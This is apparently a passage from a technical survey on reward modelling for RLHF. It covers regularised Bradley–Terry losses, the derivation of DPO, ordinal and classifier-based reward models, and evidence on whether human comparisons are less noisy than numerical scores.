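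*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares several of these on two training sets. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench in percent:

| Loss | Gemma 2B, set A | Gemma 2 2B, set A | Gemma 2B, set B | Gemma 2 2B, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.1 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
| With a margin | 62.1 | 73.9 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
| With a language-model penalty | 65.0 | 78.8 | 69.8 | 75.8 |

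Label smoothing also raised accuracy on set A, to 65.8 and 74.7. The gains were smaller on set B, where the plain loss already did better, and both changes slightly reduced Gemma 2's accuracy there. Regularisation seems to help most when the plain fit is poor.

Other tests are mixed too. *BaseReward* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, tried centring penalties with weights up to 0.1 and left them out of its final recipe. Liu and colleagues found that several published changes to the loss or the network did worse on average than the plain loss, although they checked this for only one family of models. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports a clearer benefit. Its method adds information about how strong each preference is, whereas most regularisers only restrain the fit. It gained 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, or reached the same score with about 30% fewer comparisons.

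A penalty can also target a specific weakness. *reWordBench* (2025) penalizes a reward model for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. The resulting model was also more stable under other kinds of changes, and language models trained with it produced better answers according to an AI judge.

### Fitting the policy directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the logistic loss but doesn't train a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of the reinforcement learning step, which *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes as raising the reward while staying close to a reference model. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained language model, called the policy, gives to response y, and let π_ref(y) be the reference model's probability. For each prompt, the policy should maximize

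Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c.

The constant c depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss

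−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ),

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The policy is now its own reward model, and gradient steps on this loss train it directly.

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied reward difference is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which predicts a 53% preference for the chosen response. A 73% preference requires the ratio of the two probabilities to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Making each token of a 200-token chosen response about 5% more likely is enough to produce this growth.

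DPO also has the problem of infinite estimates. Most pairs of responses are compared only once, so the chosen response always wins in the data. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Sun and colleagues recount a warning by Azar and colleagues that DPO can overfit badly for this reason. In practice, the shared weights and a limited number of training steps curb the overfitting.

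The experiments of Malik and colleagues allow a rough comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Their starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data as their reward models averaged 60.3. Reinforcement learning with most of the decent reward models gave results similar to DPO's, and the best run did better. Training a separate reward model takes more work, but developers can also use it to choose among responses after training.

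### Would a classifier do as well?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used only to pick good responses doesn't need the Bradley–Terry form, because any score that puts the responses in the right order is enough. They propose splitting each comparison into two separate examples, the response that won and the one that lost, and training an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. The reward for a response is the classifier's log-odds that it won.

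A classifier that perfectly predicts each response's chance of winning would rank responses correctly if their opponents came from the same distribution. A response with reward r beats a random opponent with probability equal to the average of σ(r − r′) over the opponents' rewards r′, and that average rises with r. If some responses face much stronger opponents than others, the classifier could rank them wrongly, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss includes each opponent's reward.

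In more than 12,000 training runs on frozen features from six language models, the classifier generally selected better responses from 500 candidates than the Bradley–Terry fit did, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from another reward model, with added noise that followed the logistic function, so the classifier's advantage can't be due to people violating the Bradley–Terry model. It more likely comes from how the two methods handle limited, noisy data.

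Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning that maximizes the average reward also depends on their sizes. For example, if one style of answer always has a reward of 2 and another has rewards of 0 and 3 equally often, the first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Cubing all the rewards keeps their order but changes the averages to 8 and 13.5, so training would now favour the second style.

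Sun and colleagues also suggest comparing responses to different prompts. Rewards then differ more on average, so labelers make fewer mistakes. In one of their examples, labelers choose correctly 67% of the time, and this rises to 84% if the variance of the rewards is ten times larger. Comparing across prompts would also help determine the constant for each prompt. In the simulations, these comparisons improved the results most when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. But the simulated labeler already had a score for every response, and a person may find it much harder to compare an answer about the sky with one about tax law.

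### Rewards as probability distributions

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating, drawn at random, is higher. Suppose the chosen response has probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen response wins with probability

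0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63.

Training maximizes the logarithm of this number. The paper shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape. The method takes its probabilities from the language model's existing output layer, so it needs no new linear output. Labels of good, normal or bad can also tie the ratings to absolute quality, which comparisons alone can't do.

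The added flexibility lets the model represent some cycles. Suppose response A has ratings of 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, B has 1, 6 and 8, and C has 3, 5 and 7. A beats B five times out of nine, B beats C five times out of nine, and C beats A five times out of nine. But all three average 5, so the cycle disappears if developers reduce each distribution to its average before reinforcement learning.

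A distribution with two peaks can also show that people disagree about a response, although it can't show who disagrees. Suppose half the users love A and hate B, and the other half feel the opposite. Each response is then rated 1 or 9 with equal probability. Drawing the two ratings independently predicts a tie half the time, but every user has a strong preference.

On four benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter ordinal model averages 74.2%, against 68.6% for a Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters. The two use different base models, so the loss alone may not explain the gap. On real people's preferences, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher, at 68.3% against 63.9%. The plain Bradley–Terry model of Liu and colleagues, with 8 billion parameters, beats the ordinal model on all four benchmarks. The 26 million curated comparisons it was trained on seem to matter more than the choice of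 loss.

### Preferences that no single reward can represent

More data can't fix a reward model that has the wrong form. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a single reward can't faithfully summarize annotators who want different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling their choices doesn't produce a neutral average preference. The result depends on who was asked and on the loss function, so fitting a reward model implicitly applies a rule for combining people's interests.

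Suppose one group of users prefers answer A to answer B by one unit of reward, and another prefers B by three units. The fitted difference depends on the groups' shares of the comparisons:

| Share of comparisons from the group that prefers A | How often A wins | Fitted reward of A minus B | Average of the users' own differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | −0.17 | −0.6 |
| 70% | 53% | 0.10 | −0.2 |

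In the first row, the fitted model scores B higher although most users prefer A. In the second, it scores A higher although B has the higher average reward. The fit therefore follows neither majority rule nor average reward, and recruiting slightly different labelers can reverse the ranking.

When preferences are cyclic, one alternative to fitting a reward is to model the probability that each response beats each other one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) discusses methods that treat training as a game between two policies and aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If three answers form a rock–paper–scissors cycle, that policy gives each one a third of the time. These methods don't need a consistent ranking, but they don't settle the conflict between groups, because the probabilities still come from pooled choices.

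### A guarantee for very wide networks

Even if a single reward does exist, a fully trained network lacks the error bars that a dueling bandit needs to choose its next pair. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, recover them for very wide networks. Their loss is the usual log-loss plus a penalty on the distance between the weights θ and their random starting values θ₀. In a wide enough network, the weights stay so close to θ₀ that the reward is almost linear in them:

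r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights at the start of training. The features are now g(x), which is fixed, so the linear theory applies again with one feature per weight.

The algorithm chooses pairs as CoLSTIM does, except that it adds no noise when picking the first item. Verma and colleagues prove that the estimated reward difference between any two items is accurate to within an error bar plus a small term for the linear approximation. The leading term of the regret bound is of order κd̃√T, as for MaxInP and CoLSTIM, but the number of features is replaced by an effective dimension d̃, which measures how many directions the gradients effectively cover. The bound is useful only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T.

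The proof requires a network far wider than any real one. Its approximation error grows in proportion to t^(4/3) with the number of comparisons, t, and shrinks only as m^(−1/6) with the width, m. Ignoring logarithms, keeping the error the same when the number of comparisons doubles requires a network 256 times as wide. The regret bound needs an error of order 1/T, where T is the total number of comparisons, so the width has to grow like T¹⁴, which is 10⁴² for 1,000 comparisons. A network in this regime also barely changes its features during training, whereas developers train the whole language model so that its features can adapt to the comparisons.

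## Are comparisons noisier than numerical scores?

One argument for calling comparisons noisier is that each has only two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 could carry almost seven. But people may make fewer mistakes when they compare two answers than when they score each one, and they may work faster. The format that can carry more information per judgement may therefore not be the one with fewer errors, or the one that gives the more accurate fitted reward for the same effort.

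### What the sign of a difference reveals

Suppose a person's score for an item is its reward plus a normal error with variance v_s. Subtracting the scores of two items estimates their reward difference Δ with variance 2v_s. The information the two scores give about Δ is the inverse of this variance, 1/(2v_s).

In Thurstone's model of a comparison, the person perceives the difference as Δ plus a normal error with variance v_c, and reports only whether the result is positive. Let u = Δ/√v_c, let Φ(u) be the area under the standard bell curve to the left of u, and let φ(u) be the curve's height there. The first item wins with probability Φ(u). The Fisher information in a yes-or-no outcome is the squared slope of its probability divided by the outcome's variance:

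I(Δ) = φ(u)² / ( v_c · Φ(u)[1 − Φ(u)] ).

If the two items are equally good, φ(0)² = 1/(2π) and Φ(0) = ½, so

I(0) = (1/2π) / (v_c/4) = 2/(πv_c).

A person who reported the perceived difference as a number would supply 1/v_c. Keeping only the sign therefore preserves 2/π of the information, or about 64%. (With the logistic errors of the Bradley–Terry model, it preserves 75%.) The loss is greater for larger gaps:

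| Gap u | Chance that the better item wins | Information kept | One comparison beats two scores if v_c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.27 v_s |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 0.88 v_s |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 0.26 v_s |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0.03 v_s |

The last column comes from requiring I(Δ) to exceed 1/(2v_s). For close items this gives v_c < 4v_s/π, or about 1.27v_s.

If people compared two items by silently scoring both and subtracting, and the errors in the two scores were independent, v_c would be 2v_s and one comparison would be less informative than two independent scores. But the errors can partly cancel, as when a judge in a generous mood scores both items too high. If the errors have correlation ρ, then v_c = 2v_s(1 − ρ), and one comparison is more informative than two independent scores when ρ is above 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36.

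So far, we have set one comparison against two scores. Now suppose people make n judgements, either all scores or all comparisons, spread evenly over d items that are close in reward. Scores estimate each reward with variance d·v_s/n. Comparisons estimate each direction of the reward differences with variance π(d − 1)v_c/(4n), so they are more precise if v_c is below (4/π)·d/(d − 1) times v_s. This factor is 2.55 for two items and falls back toward 1.27 as the number of items grows.

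### Seven crowdsourced tasks

Experiments can test whether people meet this threshold. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each task to 100 workers, randomly assigning each worker to the scoring or the comparison version. To measure errors the same way in both versions, they converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score, and counted a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those tasks "error" means the rate at which workers disagreed with each other.

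The researchers changed several figures in a longer version of the work. The table shows both the original error rates and those that Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, report:

| Task | Comparing, 2014 | Scoring, 2014 | Comparing, 2015 | Scoring, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
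| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

The gap for city distances, the most striking result of 2014, shrinks from 29 points to 3, and the result for taglines reverses. Comparing still produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but the advantage is large only for circles and piano notes. The treatment of ties also raises the error rate for scores. If 10% of the pairs had tied scores, the ties alone would add five points.

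Workers finished the comparison version sooner in every task. In the 2015 figures, scoring took between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long. These times are for whole tasks, though, and the comparison version presented the questions in pairs. If each question appeared in one pair, workers gave half as many answers in the comparison version, so a single comparison took roughly as long as a single score.

In the circle task, comparisons had an error rate of 6%, against 17% for scores. If errors are normal and, crudely, every pair has the same gap, these rates imply that v_c is about 0.75v_s, well below the threshold under which comparisons are more informative for close items. But a pair that workers order correctly 94% of the time is not close, and the sign keeps only 25% of the information about the gap. Two scores would therefore reveal about 1.5 times as much about the size of the gap as one comparison.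 Comparisons were faster, however, taking workers 98 seconds against 181 for the scores. If one comparison replaced two scores, comparing supplied about 1.2 times as much information per second.

### Why the data-processing inequality does not settle the matter

The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory that no calculation on data can add information about the quantity behind them. Scores can be turned into comparisons by ordering them, and comparisons made this way contain no more information about that quantity than the scores do. This might suggest that comparisons can never be better than scores.

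The theorem applies to comparisons computed from scores, but a worker who looks at two circles side by side makes a new observation, with its own errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by first scoring each one. Their results support this for circles and piano notes, where direct comparisons were much more accurate than comparisons computed from scores.

### Rates and constants

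Fewer errors per judgement do not guarantee a better estimate once many judgements go into one fit. Shah and colleagues study the minimax risk, which is the expected error of the best possible estimator in the worst case. With n scores spread evenly over d items, the mean squared error per item is d·v_s/n. With n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and rewards between −B and B, it lies between

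0.0008 q · d·v_c/n and (5/q²) · d·v_c/n, where q = Φ(2B/√v_c)[1 − Φ(2B/√v_c)].

Both formats therefore become more accurate at the same rate as n grows, and the better choice depends on the noise and the range of rewards but not on n or d. The bounds are too far apart to show which format is better. For B = 1 and v_c = 1, the multipliers of d·v_c/n are about 0.00002 and 10,000. Unless scores have about 10,000 times the noise variance of comparisons, the theorem does not guarantee that comparisons are more accurate. The 2015 version does not determine the exact break-even point. For close items, the calculation above gives a multiplier near π/4, or 0.79. The researchers advise collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise.

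They also fitted both models to real judgements from three tasks. In each of 100 repetitions, they drew five workers from each group, computed the maximum-likelihood estimates and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. Kendall's τ in this table measures how well two orderings agree, where 1 means the orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | τ, comparisons | τ, scores |
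|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks and smaller errors in two, while the squared errors for spelling are too close to separate. The result for city distances needs caution because the error rate and τ reported for scores don't match. If a share e of pairs is in the wrong order, τ is 1 − 2e. The original error rate of 46% corresponds to a τ of 0.08, close to the 0.085 in the table. The 2015 version changed the error rate to 20%, which corresponds to a τ of 0.60, but kept the 0.085. The mismatch might arise because a few extreme scores distorted the averages, or because the fit used the older data.

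The distinction between rates and constants also matters for Ben Yahmed and colleagues' claim that preference feedback is "as statistically efficient" as observing rewards directly. They base this claim on GINOP's regret bound, which has the same leading order as the bound for direct rewards. But one learner can always have twice the regret of another with the same leading order, and it then needs four times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. The theorem also assumes the Bradley–Terry model is correct and involves no human judgements, so it can't show whether people compare more accurately than they score.

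Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained agents in ten environments on six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons. When they added comparable noise to the underlying rewards, the reward models fitted to ratings and to comparisons both got clearly worse, and comparisons had no general advantage. This suggests that any advantage of comparisons has to come from people making fewer errors with them, which the experiment couldn't measure because the researchers set the noise themselves.

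### What agreement between judges measures

Most studies of taste have no correct answers to check against, so they measure how often judges agree. The closest recent match to the seven crowdsourced tasks is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, judged 150 paintings on five qualities such as composition and colour. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared 612 pairs in each category.

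Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the comparisons used much more data. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs, whereas each expert rated it once per quality. The experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating. A fairer test converts the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the direct comparisons and 28.7% of the converted ones. Fleiss' κ, which corrects agreement for chance and is unrelated to the curvature constant κ, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted ones. This supports the view that a single comparison is more reliable, though a five-point scale produces ties that a finer scale would avoid. It doesn't show that comparisons are more reliable when experts spend the same amount of time on each method.

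Agreement also depends on which pairs people compare. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), two annotators agreed on average in 95% of comparisons, partly because many pairs differed greatly in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% for equal items, 61% for a reward difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of about 3.6. A comparison with that largest difference provides a tenth as much information as one between equal items. High agreement can therefore mean that the judges are reliable or that the comparisons were too easy to provide much information for fitting a reward model.

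Asking the same person twice helps to separate noise from differences in taste. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each expert, and individual experts gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Between 0.10% and 4.47% of each expert's triples of paintings contained cyclic or otherwise inconsistent judgements. These experts were fairly consistent with themselves, so much of the disagreement between them probably reflects taste, which averaging can't remove in either format.

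### Reward models trained on scores and on comparisons

For language models, the most careful comparison is now two years old. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these data and tested them on RewardBench:

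| Training data and loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then comparisons by direction only | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

The third row counts a "much better" comparison three times and a "slightly better" one once. With 2,985 test items, sampling error is around half a point, so 93.0 and 92.7 are effectively equal. But the model that scored 92.7 used the strength of each preference. A model trained only on which response won scored 91.5, and the gain from combining both formats also depended on preference strength.

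The study compares complete training recipes and doesn't isolate human error. Annotators compared two responses immediately after scoring them, so the judgements weren't independent, and preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Comparing did add detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where the two had equal helpfulness scores.

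*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for numerical labels and reports that training on them gave a mean squared error in reward differences 55.92% lower than training on choices. This measure favours labels that record the size of a preference. The distribution of the numerical labels had a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic distribution used in the Bradley–Terry model.

Using both formats may be better than using only one. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with a fictitious item whose reward is the threshold between good and bad, so one penalized log-loss covers both kinds of data. In simulations with 100 items, ratings, comparisons and an even mix performed almost equally well when every judgement used the same amount of the budget. The mix did best when a comparison used three or eight times as much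 of the budget as a rating and errors about the best items mattered most. The learner first used ratings to find promising items, then compared those with each other. In one setting, the weighted correlation with the true rewards was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with the mix. However, the simulated user could rate the same item many times with fresh errors, which a real person who remembers the first rating can't do.

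Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings and the ratings on which experts agreed most to fix the scale. With the ratings, the scores from two fitting methods differed by an average of 0.157 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without them.

### Personal scales and drifting standards

In the painting study, the experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. If the strictest expert rates painting A and the most lenient rates painting B, B gets a 1.35-point advantage unrelated to its quality. Fitting a separate offset for each rater corrects this, and least squares keeps its closed form because the offsets enter linearly. If everyone rates every item, the offsets cancel, but experts who use the extremes still influence the average most.

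Offsets cancel in a comparison too, but comparisons still have a scale that varies from person to person, because some people choose more consistently than others. Suppose the reward difference between two answers is 1 for one person and 3 for another. When their choices are pooled, the higher-reward answer wins 84% of the time, which gives a fitted difference of 1.67 instead of the average of 2.

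One person's standards can also change over time. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used continuous scores from 50 people who watched agents learn three games. They suspected that people reward exploration early on and expect results later, because similar behaviour received very different scores, though ordinary noise could also explain this. They therefore compared scores only within windows of ten consecutive clips, about five seconds long. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these comparisons led to better agents than models trained on the raw scores.

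The comparisons in this case come from the scores, so by the data-processing inequality they contain no new information. They help because subtracting neighbouring scores removes slow drift that the regression model would otherwise try to fit. Each window of ten scores yields 45 comparisons, but only nine independent differences. A standard error that treated all 45 as independent would be much too small.

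### Close calls and ties

Discarding disputed pairs removes many of the closely matched comparisons, which are the most informative. It also exaggerates the fitted reward differences. Suppose three people independently judge each pair and an analyst keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. If each person chooses A over B with odds e^Δ, the odds that A wins among the kept pairs are e^(3Δ). The filter therefore triples every fitted reward difference, which preserves the order of the items but makes the model far too confident.

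Wang and colleagues used a similar filter. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs whose judgements were too far apart or whose average rounded to zero. With their response scale, a pair with three judgements could pass only if all three favoured the same response. The filter raised a weighted measure of agreement from 0.489 to 0.878, but this largely reflects which pairs they kept. The increase is therefore not evidence that comparisons are more reliable than helpfulness ratings, which had an agreement of 0.791. The filter may still have helped training, since RewardBench depends on the order of the rewards and not on their scale.

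Ties are another way to handle close calls. Suppose A beats B in four of ten comparisons, loses two and ties four. Dropping the ties gives a reward difference of log(4/2), or 0.69. Counting each tie as half a win and half a loss gives log(6/4), or 0.41. Ji and Chen's method treats scores within 5% of the full range of each other in this way. Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhao and colleagues fitted as a check, gives ties their own probability:

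P(A wins) : P(tie) : P(B wins) = π_A : ν√(π_Aπ_B) : π_B.

Here π is the exponential of an item's reward and ν measures how readily people declare a tie. For these two items, the estimate is again 0.69. With more items, ties also help show which pairs are close.

In theory, a tie option makes a comparison more informative. With normal errors and well-placed boundaries between answers, three answers preserve up to 81% of the information in the perceived difference between equal items, compared with 64% for two. Six grades of preference preserve up to 94%. To reach 81%, people would have to declare a tie in about 46% of comparisons between equal items, and everyone would need the same boundaries. In the painting study, tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7%, and the experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted annotators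 to look harder for differences.

### Mislabelled pairs

Some errors have nothing to do with how close two items are, such as when a labeler clicks the wrong button or misreads the instructions. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, the first item wins with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

Christiano and colleagues assumed a flip rate of 10% for their simulated labelers in 2017, as Metz and colleagues note. At that rate, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to a single pair shrinks a reward difference of 1 to 0.78 and a difference of 3 to 1.83. The fitted difference can't exceed log 9 however much better one item is, as with label smoothing. Flips also reduce the information in a comparison, to 64% of its original value when the two items are equally good and to 24% when their rewards differ by 3.

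Putting the probability above into the likelihood limits the influence of any single label, because the loss from one comparison can't exceed −log ε. But a nonconstant function that is bounded above can't be convex, so the correction removes the guarantee that every local minimum is global. Estimating ε also requires repeated judgements or a good model of the rewards, since a high error rate and a small reward difference look the same in a single pair.

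Some errors in comparisons favour the response in a particular position. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the last response people read makes a stronger impression. Randomizing the order stops position bias from systematically favouring one model's responses, but the bias still adds noise.

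### Response times

The time a person takes to choose can reveal how strong the preference is. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates at a rate proportional to the reward difference, with random fluctuations. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary on either side. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and if Δ is the reward difference on its scale, the mean decision time relative to an even pair is

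tanh(Δ/2) / (Δ/2).

Even pairs therefore take longest. Applying the formulas for the variance of the two estimators to a single repeated pair shows how much the times could add:

| Reward difference | Chance that the better item wins | Relative decision time | Choices without times that match one with a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 34 |
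| 10 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 1,100 |

Response times add no information when two options are equally preferred, but they still help distinguish between large differences in reward when the choices are almost certain. For linear rewards, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if only choices are used, but linearly if response times are included.

The method first fits a rough reward r̃ to the choices and estimates the expected decision time t for each pair. It codes a win as Y = 1 and a loss as Y = −1, and then chooses the reward difference r that minimizes the average of

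[Y − (T − t)r̃ − r·t]²,

where T is the observed time. Small errors in r̃ and t have almost no effect on the result. With r̃ and t fixed and r linear in the features, this last step is ordinary least squares and has a closed form, although the rough fit before it still needs iteration.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task with images, where it beat fits to choices alone. Their main analysis assumes it is known how long people need to take in the two options, and they note that for language this time may depend on the text. A labeler comparing two long answers may spend most of the recorded time reading, so that time would reflect the answers' length more than the strength of the preference.
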